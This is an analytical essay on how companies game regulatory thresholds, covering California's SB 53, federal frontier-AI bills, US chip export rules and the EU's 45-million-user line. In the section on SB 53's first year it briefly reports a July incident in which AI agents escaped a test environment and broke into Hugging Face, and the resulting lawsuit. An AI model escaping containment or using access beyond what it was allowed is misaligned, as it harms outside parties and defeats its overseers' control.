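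The more serious objection is that revenue has little to do with danger. A developer with $510 million in revenue must publish a risk assessment, while one with $490 million and an equally capable model need not. The legislature partly conceded this point, acknowledging in the law's findings that models from smaller companies may in future pose significant catastrophic risks and require new legislation. The compute threshold also has gaps. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) gives DeepSeek as an example of a developer outside the law despite weaknesses that tests had found in its models.

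Despite its praise, the Reason Foundation expects the compute threshold to become outdated, because algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a developer in November 2026 could match a model trained with 10^26 operations in October 2023 with only about 2 × 10^25 operations. The revenue test doesn't correct this, because it applies only after a model has passed the compute threshold.

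Critics also object to the cliff at $500 million in revenue. How much it matters depends on the cost of the duties and the developer's profit margin. If the duties cost $5 million a year and the developer keeps 10% of its revenue as profit, it needs another $50 million in revenue to cover them. A developer that would otherwise have revenue between $500 million and $550 million would then make more money by staying at $500 million.

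A company whose sales double every year would pass through that range in about 50 days. It has little reason to slow its growth for such a small saving, though it might postpone a few invoices around New Year. Bunching at revenue thresholds is more plausible among slow-growing companies, few of which train frontier models.

### The first year

California's SB 53 had been in force for less than eleven months by mid-November 2026, and it produces little public evidence about who is covered. The law doesn't require developers to register, state their training compute or say whether they exceed the revenue threshold. A developer that considers itself not covered publishes nothing, and outsiders can't tell whether it is exempt or breaking the law. The reports that developers send the state on incidents and internal risks are exempt from public-records requests. The state's first anonymised summaries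 are due in January 2027.

Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* found that the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released an official reporting system, and developers had to use the contact details on its website. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center now takes the reports. In February, Wiener, who wrote the law, said it was too soon to judge whether it was effective, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

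The largest enforcement action so far is against a company well above both thresholds. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. He alleged public nuisance and breach of the Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Neither claim depends on training compute or revenue, so Bonta could have brought them against a developer of any size. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

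SB 53's own reporting duty may not have covered the attack. The enacted definition of a critical safety incident includes a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also includes harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, which the state could argue happened here. The July 2025 draft also covered loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", which would have fitted a break-in much better. A developer doesn't need to game a threshold if the reporting duty it triggers doesn't cover the event that regulators want to know about.

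Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August OpenAI proposed a wider law, which would require developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's security. Bonta's complaint, however, alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, according to Johnson (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. If that allegation is correct, the state would also struggle to obtain the training records it needed to challenge a developer's compute figure.

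The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), whose lead writer was Scott Singer, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to stricter rules. Developers design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check the claims. Singer and his co-writers say the choice of which companies to cover is one of the early decisions that will shape the law for years. They also want California to improve its ability to evaluate and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI.

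The California Department of Technology is reviewing which companies the *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* should cover. It accepted public comments until June 2026, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can determine their status before training, whether the definition is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. The compute threshold meets the first two criteria fairly well but fails the third, because developers don't have to disclose their compute totals. Requiring every developer above, say, 3 × 10^25 operations to report its total to the state confidentially would help, and would cost little compared with the training run.

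Legislators may make the duties heavier before they reconsider which developers they apply to. In November 2026 a panel of experts appointed by Newsom recommended licensed auditors, incident reports within 48 hours and a state power to order an emergency shutdown, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The panel would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors, whom legislators dropped from SB 53 before passing it. If such changes raised the yearly cost of large-developer status from $5 million to $20 million, a developer with a 10% margin would earn more by holding revenue at $500 million than by growing to any amount below $700 million. A company whose sales double every year would take almost six months to grow from $500 million to $700 million, long enough to make a joint venture or a change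 of ownership worth considering.

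## The 2026 federal proposals: where to draw the line and around whom

Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI by the start of December 2026, but two prominent proposals would override much of the state legislation. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the first, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in July. It was awaiting action by the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The second is a draft bill that the AI developer Anthropic shared with a few congressional offices and that leaked in October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* quotes the company as saying that the draft represents the proposals in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June.

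A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal sets its threshold by compute alone. Developers above it would have to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

| Proposal | Training compute | Test of the company | Who could change the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
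| FRONTIER Act, lowest tier | Above 10^26 | None | A Commerce official, upwards only |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" | Above 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | The same official, upwards only |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" | Above 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | The same official, upwards only |
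| Anthropic's framework | Above 10^25 | In a year, AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion | Probably only Congress, if the draft bill became law |
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Above 10^26 | None | The Energy Secretary, with the approval of Congress |

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that each tier of the FRONTIER Act keeps the duties of the tiers below it. Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents, normally within 72 hours. Large developers would also register, publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit. Very large developers would also have to hire a government-licensed organisation to assess their safeguards continuously. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the top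 tier would cover roughly five companies.

The Act's financial thresholds are lower than they look because they cover three years. Revenue of $50 million over 36 months is about $17 million a year, compared with $500 million a year in the state laws. The test is also repeated on the first day of each month. The developer in the California example starts selling in February 2027 and earns $900 million by December. If its sales came in evenly and it had already spent $1 billion on AI, it would count as large on 1 March, ten months earlier than in California. Postponing invoices would delay this by a month or two at most.

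The Commerce Department would publish the register, so outsiders could also see which companies accept that they are large developers. California has no such list. A large developer that failed to register would face a fine of $10,000 a day, and its rivals would have a reason to point out its absence.

### Changing the numbers

Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them by regulation, with 180 days' notice. Only Congress could lower them. Yet the Under Secretary would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are often a reason to lower a threshold. If a new method produced dangerous models at 5 × 10^25 operations, the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover their developers.

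In comments on the draft of California's expert report, the Institute for Law & AI called updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy and warned that a threshold can come to cover too much, too little, or both. The one-way power addresses only the problem of covering too much. But it gives developers certainty, because a company outside the rules would stay outside unless it grew or Congress acted.

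Anthropic's draft seems to give officials even less discretion. In comments collected in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft's rulemaking powers almost nonexistent and the FRONTIER Act's very strong. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, it said regulators should be able to update rules as the technology changed.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill lets an official propose a broader or narrower definition, but a divided Congress might never vote on the proposal. The bill also ties the heavy duty of testing before release to a single compute threshold, so it would give developers the strongest reason to keep their compute just below 10^26.

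### Revenue or research spending

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would apply its rules only to models above 10^25 operations whose developers exceed either of the two financial thresholds. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes both as yearly amounts. Let a, b and c be the costs of getting below the compute, revenue and spending thresholds. Then

cost of escaping the FRONTIER Act's large tier = the smallest of a, b and c

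cost of escaping Anthropic's framework = the smaller of a and b + c

Suppose a developer has no revenue, spends $2 billion on AI research in a year and trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. For this developer b is zero, so it can escape a test that requires revenue at no expense by putting off its first product. Under Anthropic's framework, that delay would not help, and the developer would have to cut $1 billion from its research spending or shrink its largest run to a thirtieth of the planned size.

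The FRONTIER Act only partly covers developers that spend heavily but have little or no revenue. Its sponsors' June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), set a minimum revenue even for ordinary frontier developers, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted. *Congress moves at tech pace* credits the July bill with fixing this by applying the basic duties to developers without revenue. But a developer would still not need a safety framework or audit until it had earned $50 million, however much it spent.

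Counting spending raises questions that counting revenue does not. The FRONTIER Act includes any amount "paid or incurred" for AI development, training, modification, security or evaluation, whether the company expenses it immediately or spreads it over several years. A developer couldn't exclude a chip purchase by treating it as a long-term investment, but it would still have to divide shared costs. If it pays $2.4 billion for a cluster and uses it 45% of the time for development and the rest to serve customers, development accounts for $1.08 billion. At 40%, development accounts for $960 million, which is below the threshold. The Act's definition gives no method for dividing these costs, though machine logs would help an auditor check the split.

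If an investor that owns a cloud company supplies $1.2 billion of computing for $700 million in cash and some shares, the developer could argue that only the cash counts. Developers could also stay under a yearly threshold by timing their payments. A developer that pays for $1.8 billion of research in two equal parts, in December and January, has spent only $900 million in each calendar year. The FRONTIER Act's 36-month window would include both payments. Tax relief gives companies a reason to report more research spending, so a company that reported much less to the Commerce Department than to the tax authority might have to explain the difference.

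### The dispute over 10^25

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, attacked Anthropic's draft the day after the leak, writing that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he argued that smaller developers would find the costs harder to absorb than the leading laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. The article puts leading models at about 10^27 operations, 100 times the proposed threshold.

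Sacks is right that 10^25 no longer marks the frontier, and a well-funded start-up can afford the roughly $7 million of computing needed to reach it. Anthropic answers that the financial tests keep small firms out. *David Sacks Says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already said in August that the rules the company favoured would exempt companies below a certain level of revenue or spending.

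Whether that answer holds for the draft bill depends on how the bill defines a covered developer, and no published account of the dispute quotes that definition. 24/7 Wall St. says the draft classifies models above 10^25 as frontier systems, but its article mentions no financial test. Baker Botts takes the coverage test from the June framework. In a later issue of his newsletter, thezvi, Mowshowitz calls the draft the FRONTIER Act "with modifications in both directions", which doesn't establish whether the draft copies that Act's lowest tier, where compute alone triggers duties.

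The difference matters to a start-up with a model of 3 × 10^25 operations, $40 million in revenue and $200 million in research spending. If the draft follows the framework, the start-up has no duties. If compute alone triggers the basic duties, it must at least publish reports and disclose incidents. The second case would support Sacks's claim about who falls within the law, but not necessarily his claim about cost, since the paperwork could cost little compared with the roughly $21 million of computing in the training run. His prediction about most of Silicon Valley would come true only if the law had a compute-only tier or a great many companies spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

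A low compute threshold also makes gaming harder when a financial test protects small firms. To get a model of 10^27 operations under a threshold of 10^25, a developer must cut the run by 99% or split it into 100 pieces. With a threshold of 10^26, a 90% cut or ten pieces would be enough. The lower threshold would also cover a distilled model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, for which California requires no transparency report. If the financial tests apply to every duty, raising the threshold to 10^26 would not help start-ups below them, but it would exempt rich companies whose largest models fall between 10^25 and 10^26.

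Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic will rewrite part of the draft. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, listed four main criticisms, none of them about the compute threshold: the override of state laws, the power to block a model, the scale of harm that triggers that power, and whether the draft reflects the summer's incidents.

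### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) go further than adding a spending test. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, they argue that a law should cover large AI developers as organisations, for example once their yearly spending on AI research or computing passes a set amount. They note that powerful systems now combine several models with other software, so the training compute of one model is a weaker and weaker guide to what a system can do. They also doubt that a regulator could easily keep a compute threshold current.

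Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some of the danger comes from how a company behaves. Its staff may leak a new training method, or an insider may sabotage a system that safety depends on, and neither risk is tied to a particular model. US law already regulates banks and insurers as companies, partly because their products change too fast for rules about each product. Ball and Ramakrishnan would still allow some requirements for individual models, but as part of a regime for the whole company. They estimate that five to ten US firms build frontier systems.

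A pure spending test would defeat most of the methods of gaming described so far. Splitting a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations in two leaves the computing bill at about $105 million. Shrinking a run lowers the total only if the company doesn't spend the savings on another run. The total also includes the cost of failed experiments, private synthetic data and large parent models that never leave the company, so nobody has to decide which operations contributed to which model. A company could still avoid the test by spending less, moving the spending elsewhere or labelling it as something else.

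Neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's framework goes that far, because both also require a model above a compute threshold. A company with $20 billion of research spending could still escape by keeping every model below the threshold. The FRONTIER Act makes one form of splitting harder than California's law does. It defines a frontier model by the total compute from the original run and later modifications, without California's reference to the compute "the person has used". If a subsidiary doubled the compute used to train its parent's 9 × 10^25-operation model, the subsidiary would have trained a frontier model.

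New entrants are the hardest case for tests based on a company's size. A newcomer that spends $900 million and earns nothing is outside Anthropic's framework, although a run of 10^26 operations would cost less than a tenth of its budget. California law would give that newcomer basic duties, but Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting, so depending on the wording, the newcomer could end up with fewer duties than it has now. The FRONTIER Act also overrides state laws, but its compute-only tier would still cover this developer. Ball's draft statute has a wider gap because its test is 25 million monthly US users, averaged over a year, and a laboratory that keeps its best model for internal use would never meet it.

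Subsidiaries are easier to deal with, provided the law defines them properly. The FRONTIER Act adds up the revenue and spending of affiliates, but its definition mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that leaves out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. This is probably a drafting mistake, and Congress could correct it with a few words. Joint ventures are harder. A spending test catches a venture that pays for its own training, even if it has no revenue. But if the owners pay for the computing, the venture may have little spending to count, and the owners can argue that they trained nothing.

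Large companies with a small AI business raise the opposite problem. The FRONTIER Act counts all revenue, so a carmaker could meet its revenue tests on car sales alone. Anthropic's framework counts only AI revenue, which avoids that problem, but an advertising company would have to estimate how much of its income comes from the AI that chooses its advertisements, and it could defend almost any figure. A general test of AI research spending has a similar flaw, because a carmaker that spent $3 billion on self-driving software would meet it even if it had never trained a general-purpose model. Ball and Ramakrishnan exclude such specialised systems from their proposal, so a law based on it would need a narrower definition of AI research or some test of what the company builds. In both federal proposals, the compute threshold serves as that test, but it also gives developers a reason to keep their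 models small.

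## US chip export limits: products built to fit under a line

Nobody has documented an AI developer shrinking a training run to stay below a threshold, so the arguments about state and federal law rest largely on predictions. Chip makers, however, have openly redesigned products to fit under a numerical limit. In October 2022, the United States began restricting exports of AI chips to China based on the chips' capabilities. Nvidia, the largest AI chip maker, responded to each of the first two versions of the limits with new chips that fell just outside them.

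The limits apply to a chip's speed, not to an amount of computation. The main measure, total processing performance, is the trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An A100 does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 4,992. It does twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same score, so a seller gains nothing by quoting the speed in another format.

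### The 2022 rule and the slower links

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence only for chips that both scored 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The bureau would normally refuse a licence for China. The A100 narrowly met both conditions. Its successor, the H100, met them easily, with a score of 15,832 and links of 900 gigabytes a second.

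Nvidia introduced the A800 for Chinese customers in November 2022 and the H800 in March 2023. These were versions of the A100 and H100 with links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. Both kept their full processing speed, and neither needed a licence. The rule covered any chip "programmable to have" the higher link speed, so a limit that buyers could remove in software would not have been enough.

As under California's law, getting below either threshold was enough. Link speed was the easier one for Nvidia to lower, because most customers care less about it than about processing speed.

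The effect of a slower link depends on the software. Chips that train a model together alternate between calculating and exchanging results. Suppose an H100 spends 80 milliseconds of each step calculating and 20 milliseconds exchanging results. On an H800 the exchange would take 45 milliseconds, so the step would take 125 milliseconds instead of 100. But if the software lets the chip exchange one batch of results while it calculates the next, the exchange finishes within the 80 milliseconds of calculation and the slower link adds no delay.

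DeepSeek trained its V3 model this way. By the company's account, it used 2,048 H800s for about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly two months, and wrote software that let the chips exchange data while they calculated. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so the usual formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. R1, the reasoning model mentioned earlier, is built on V3. DeepSeek's account shows that the H800 was good enough to train a model that competed with leading American ones, but not how much faster or cheaper the work would have been on H100s.

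### The 2023 rule and the H20

The Bureau of Industry and Security came to a similar conclusion a year after its first rule. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that some chips outside the limits offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the new rule dropped the condition on link speed, which Nvidia had designed its chips for China around. A score of 4,800 was now enough by itself to require a licence.

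The bureau also added a measure called performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop sellers from replacing one powerful chip with several small ones. Suppose a seller divides a chip that scores 9,600 on 600 square millimetres into three that each score 3,200 on 200 square millimetres. Each scores below 4,800, but a customer who buys all three has as much processing power as before. Their density is still 16, however, and the 2023 rule required a licence for any data-centre chip with a density of at least 5.92 and a score of at least 1,600. The density test does roughly what an aggregation rule does for training runs, without anyone having to count how many chips a customer buys.

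Below these limits the bureau created a second tier. An exporter could send chips in that tier to China after notifying the bureau, which then had 25 days to object. To escape both tiers, a data-centre chip had to meet one of three descriptions:

- a score below 1,600
- a score below 2,400 and a density below 3.2
- a score below 4,800 and a density below 1.6

The table compares Nvidia's chips with the two rules. The densities are calculated from chip areas of about 826 square millimetres for the A100 and A800 and 814 for the others.

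| Chip | Score | Links (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) | Density | Licence under the 2022 rule | Licence under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | 2.9 | No | No |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |

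Nvidia developed the H20 to comply with these rules (Fortune, 2025). Its score is 32 points below 2,400, and its density is also under the limit for that range. The density is low because the H20 is a full-sized chip with most of its processing capacity missing. A 400-square-millimetre chip with the same score would have a density of 5.92, exactly enough to require a licence.

The H20 has 15% of the H100's processing speed, but it has the same links to other chips and faster memory. This makes it poor for training but good for running a finished model. To produce each token of an answer, the hardware has to read the model's parameters from memory, and for a single user the reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic. A model with 70 billion parameters stored in 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H20 can read that about 57 times a second and an H100 about 48 times, so the H20 can answer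 a single user faster.

Nvidia cut the H20's speed more than was necessary to avoid the licence requirement. A chip of the same area with twice the H20's score would still have had a density just under 5.92, so it would have required only a notification. Nvidia probably went lower because officials could refuse the sale after receiving a notification. A seller planning to ship billions of dollars' worth of chips may treat that risk much as it treats a ban.

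### A licence requirement without a number

In December 2024 the bureau added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. The H20 has this memory built in but stayed on sale. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send the H20 to China. The requirement also applied to any chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof", as Nvidia reported in a filing. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nellis and Freifeld report in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the restriction also covered AMD's MI308.

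The H20 restriction was closer to the European Commission's power to designate a model than to a threshold. Officials chose a chip that had passed every numerical test and based the new limit on its remaining strengths. They acted about 17 months after the 2023 rule took effect, and Nvidia had been selling the chip for much of that time. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter ending in April 2025, along with a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. Designing to the threshold was therefore profitable until officials intervened, but it then became expensive because Nvidia had built up stock for a single market.

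The US government cleared the H20 for export again in mid-2025, about half a year before it allowed the far more capable H200, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

### The 2026 rule and the market

The H200 has the same processing speed as the H100 but faster memory. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* explains that each chip would pass through the US for inspection and a 25% duty.

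The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned that decision into a rule in January. It replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have memory speeds below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Every chip in the table is below both figures. AMD's MI325X comes closest to the processing limit, with a score of about 20,800 according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a post on a hardware vendor's blog. The government apparently fitted the threshold to the MI325X, which was already on the market and which the rule names as an example of a chip that qualifies. Bunching is evidence of gaming only if the threshold came before the product, so the MI325X's 1% gap is not evidence of gaming.

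The 2026 rule also makes it hard to design a chip to fit just under the new limits. It applies only to chips that were already on sale in the US when the bureau published it, and the exporter must explain any change to a model's specifications since launch. For each product, the total processing power exported to China may not exceed half of what US customers have received, so a chip made only for China would have a quota of zero. Before each shipment, an independent American laboratory must test a sample to confirm the chips' processing performance, memory speed and link speed. The rule defines memory speed and link speed so that a seller cannot leave a connection to memory out of both.

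Few chips have reached China under this rule. By May the US had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia had delivered none, partly because Beijing had discouraged the purchases, according to Reuters' *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family chips in the quarter that ended in October. In November it said it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports, according to a Reuters report in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

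### Renting instead of buying

Chinese companies could also rent time on unrestricted American chips in other countries, which appeared lawful and required no redesign. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips as data centres there served Chinese customers. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had advised that the export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

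A November 2026 rule closed most of this gap with another threshold. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives companies based in or owned from China access to a combined score of more than 12 million, equivalent to about 750 H100s. The data centre itself needs a licence if it starts offering such access later. At 40% utilisation, a customer just below the limit would need about a year for a training run of 10^25 operations and more than ten years for one of 10^26.

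The new threshold counts data centres together if they share computing resources or workloads, and it also counts access through an intermediary, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. A customer that spread one training run over ten sites would probably exceed the limit, but one that rented 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites for separate jobs might not. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers see, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This exemption gives data centres a reason to describe a customer's work as a recommender system.

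Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The bureau also maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals, because the rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China. That reading helps the bureau act against earlier avoidance, but it makes the bureau's published advice less reliable for companies trying to comply.

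### Whether the amended rule worked better

The 2023 rule meant that lawful redesign required giving up much more performance. To get around the 2022 rule, Nvidia cut link speed by a third on one chip and by just over half on another, without losing any processing speed. The 2023 rule forced it to give up 85% of the H100's processing speed. Customers still wanted the resulting chip, the H20, but it was much less useful for training large models, the use that most worried the bureau. Smuggling breaks the rule instead of fitting within it, and the November rule addresses it by requiring licences for most advanced chips sent to five countries with a high risk of diversion.

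This improvement came from simplifying the rule as well as adding to it. The 2022 rule applied only to chips that met two conditions, and the most important change was to make a high processing score sufficient by itself. The density measure and the second tier then made it harder for sellers to divide the same performance among small chips or to stop just short of the main limit.

Under a single limit of 4,800 in 2022, a product just above the limit would have needed only a small cut to get below it, as the theory of notches predicts. Nvidia could have brought the A100 under by reducing its processing speed by 4%, although the H100 would have needed a 70% reduction. The 2023 rule was close to a uniform threshold for gaming chips, because it exempted them from the density test and from notification if they scored below 4,800. Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 4090, scored about 5,300. The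 company brought out a Chinese version, the 4090 D, with 11% fewer processing cores and a score of about 4,700.

The added detail had drawbacks. Some companies had told the Bureau of Industry and Security that the 2022 rule was so complex that only a few specialists could understand it, and that smaller firms would either break it unknowingly or stop lawful exports to be safe. One argued that simpler controls would work better. The bureau disagreed that the rule was so hard to understand, but it simplified the calculations. It also defended focused controls as a way to spare civilian trade, while admitting that they "can be more complex" than broad ones. In explaining the 2023 rule, the bureau told one commenter that it had kept the measure of link speed, but the rule's text omits that measure and the bureau's own summary confirms its removal.

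The record since 2025 is a poor test of either rule. Nvidia has had less reason to design another chip for China because the US government began licensing the standard H200 and the Chinese government has limited what its companies can buy. If Nvidia has stopped redesigning chips to fit under the limits, these political decisions may explain it better than the thresholds do.

### What carries over to training thresholds

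When a threshold measures only some of the properties that make a product useful, companies can comply while keeping the others. Nvidia kept processing speed when the chip export rule depended on link speed, and kept links and memory when it depended on processing. A training threshold similarly leaves distillation and heavy inference unrestricted. The bureau took a year to respond to the A800 and about 17 months to respond to the H20, even though it didn't need new legislation. Congress would probably take longer to lower the FRONTIER Act's thresholds.

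Limits on chips are much easier to enforce than limits on training runs. Nvidia publishes specifications because it has to sell the product, and a laboratory can buy or borrow a chip and measure it. This is why the redesigns are well documented. The hardware checks on training runs are too imprecise to tell whether a run near the threshold crossed it, so the lack of known gaming in AI training is weak evidence that developers don't do it.

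The incentives also differ greatly. Before the export limits tightened, Nvidia had about 95% of China's market for advanced chips, according to Reuters, and its chief executive later put the share at effectively zero. Avoiding a licence requirement was worth billions of dollars a quarter, enough to pay for a new product. Developers had no comparable reason to redesign a model to avoid the light federal reporting duty proposed in 2024. Nvidia's behaviour is a better guide to how they might respond to a rule that can keep a model off the market, such as the pre-release testing in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Judging by the H20, they might respond the same way to a reporting duty if they expect the report to lead to a refusal.

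## The EU's 45-million-user line: a threshold that rests on self-reported numbers

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Unlike a chip's speed, which any buyer can measure, a platform's user count can be worked out only from logs that the platform holds. The law therefore relies on each platform to publish its own count, much as AI laws rely on developers to add up their own training compute.

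A platform above the threshold must assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content and harm to children. It must also pay for yearly independent audits, keep a public archive of its advertisements and give researchers access to data. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), the European Commission fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million in May 2026 for failing to assess the risks from illegal products. With fewer than 45 million users, Temu would not have had that duty, so a platform near the threshold has a strong reason to care how it counts them.

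### How the count works

According to the European Commission, platforms and search engines had to publish their first user figures by 17 February 2023 and must update them at least every six months. The law counts "active recipients", a broader group than registered users. Karadzic and Alvarado Rincón (2026) point out in *What a Growing Telegram Disinformation Network Reveals About the DSA* that under the Commission's guidance, anyone exposed to content on the platform counts. This includes someone who reads a public page without an account.

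Platforms struggle to count logged-out visitors because they can't easily tell whether a visitor on a phone is the same person as one on a laptop. LinkedIn reports 45.2 million logged-in users and 132.5 million logged-out visits, according to the European Commission's list of designated services. Adding the two figures wouldn't give the number of people, because one person can make dozens of visits.

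The DSA lets the Commission set a binding method for counting users, but the Commission has not done so, as Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) explains. Platforms have also published statements without exact numbers. In February 2023 Amazon said only that its store had more than 45 million users, according to the EU General Court's *Amazon EU Sàrl v Commission* (2025). The Commission now lists the store as having 181.3 million users.

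Outsiders rarely have a good way to check these figures. Access Now's *Mapping of Very Large Online Platforms (VLOPs)* (2023) compared Facebook's count of 255 million logged-in users with an estimate of more than 400 million. But the estimate was for Europe, which has many more people than the EU, so the gap does not show that Facebook undercounted.

The Commission can demand data from a platform and fine it for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Reuters' *EU designates XNXX as very large online platform under Digital Services Act* (2024). It can also reject a platform's figure and designate it using other data, after giving the platform ten working days to respond. The extra duties start four months after designation. To leave the list, a platform must stay below the threshold for an uninterrupted year, according to the text of Article 33 in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art.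 11 — 48)*. A brief dip in users therefore doesn't get a platform off the list, which gives others more reason to avoid crossing the threshold.

### Stripchat and Pornhub: whose estimate to trust

In February 2023 Technius, the owner of the adult site Stripchat, declared 31.8 million monthly users. It used data from Similarweb, a company that estimates web traffic, and deducted 49% for "bounced" visits, in which someone opens a page and leaves without doing anything else. The Commission rejected the deduction, arrived at more than 62 million users and designated the site that December. Taking 49% off 62 million gives 31.6 million, so the deduction explains nearly all of the difference.

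The Commission objected that Similarweb's figure for unique visitors already left out many bounced visits. Suppose 100 people open a site and 49 leave at once, so 51 are real users. If Similarweb has already removed 40 of the 49, its figure is 60. Deducting another 49% leaves about 31, far below the true 51.

The EU's General Court upheld Stripchat's designation in October 2026. Adnkronos' *Stripchat è piattaforma molto grande* reports that the judges found Technius's method had "artificially" reduced the user count. ABC Color's *Justicia UE avala que Bruselas designara a Stripchat como plataforma* (2026) reports that Similarweb had by then revised its method and put Stripchat at 37.3 million users for the same period. The court held that a later correction could not make the decision unlawful, because the Commission had to decide on the data it had.

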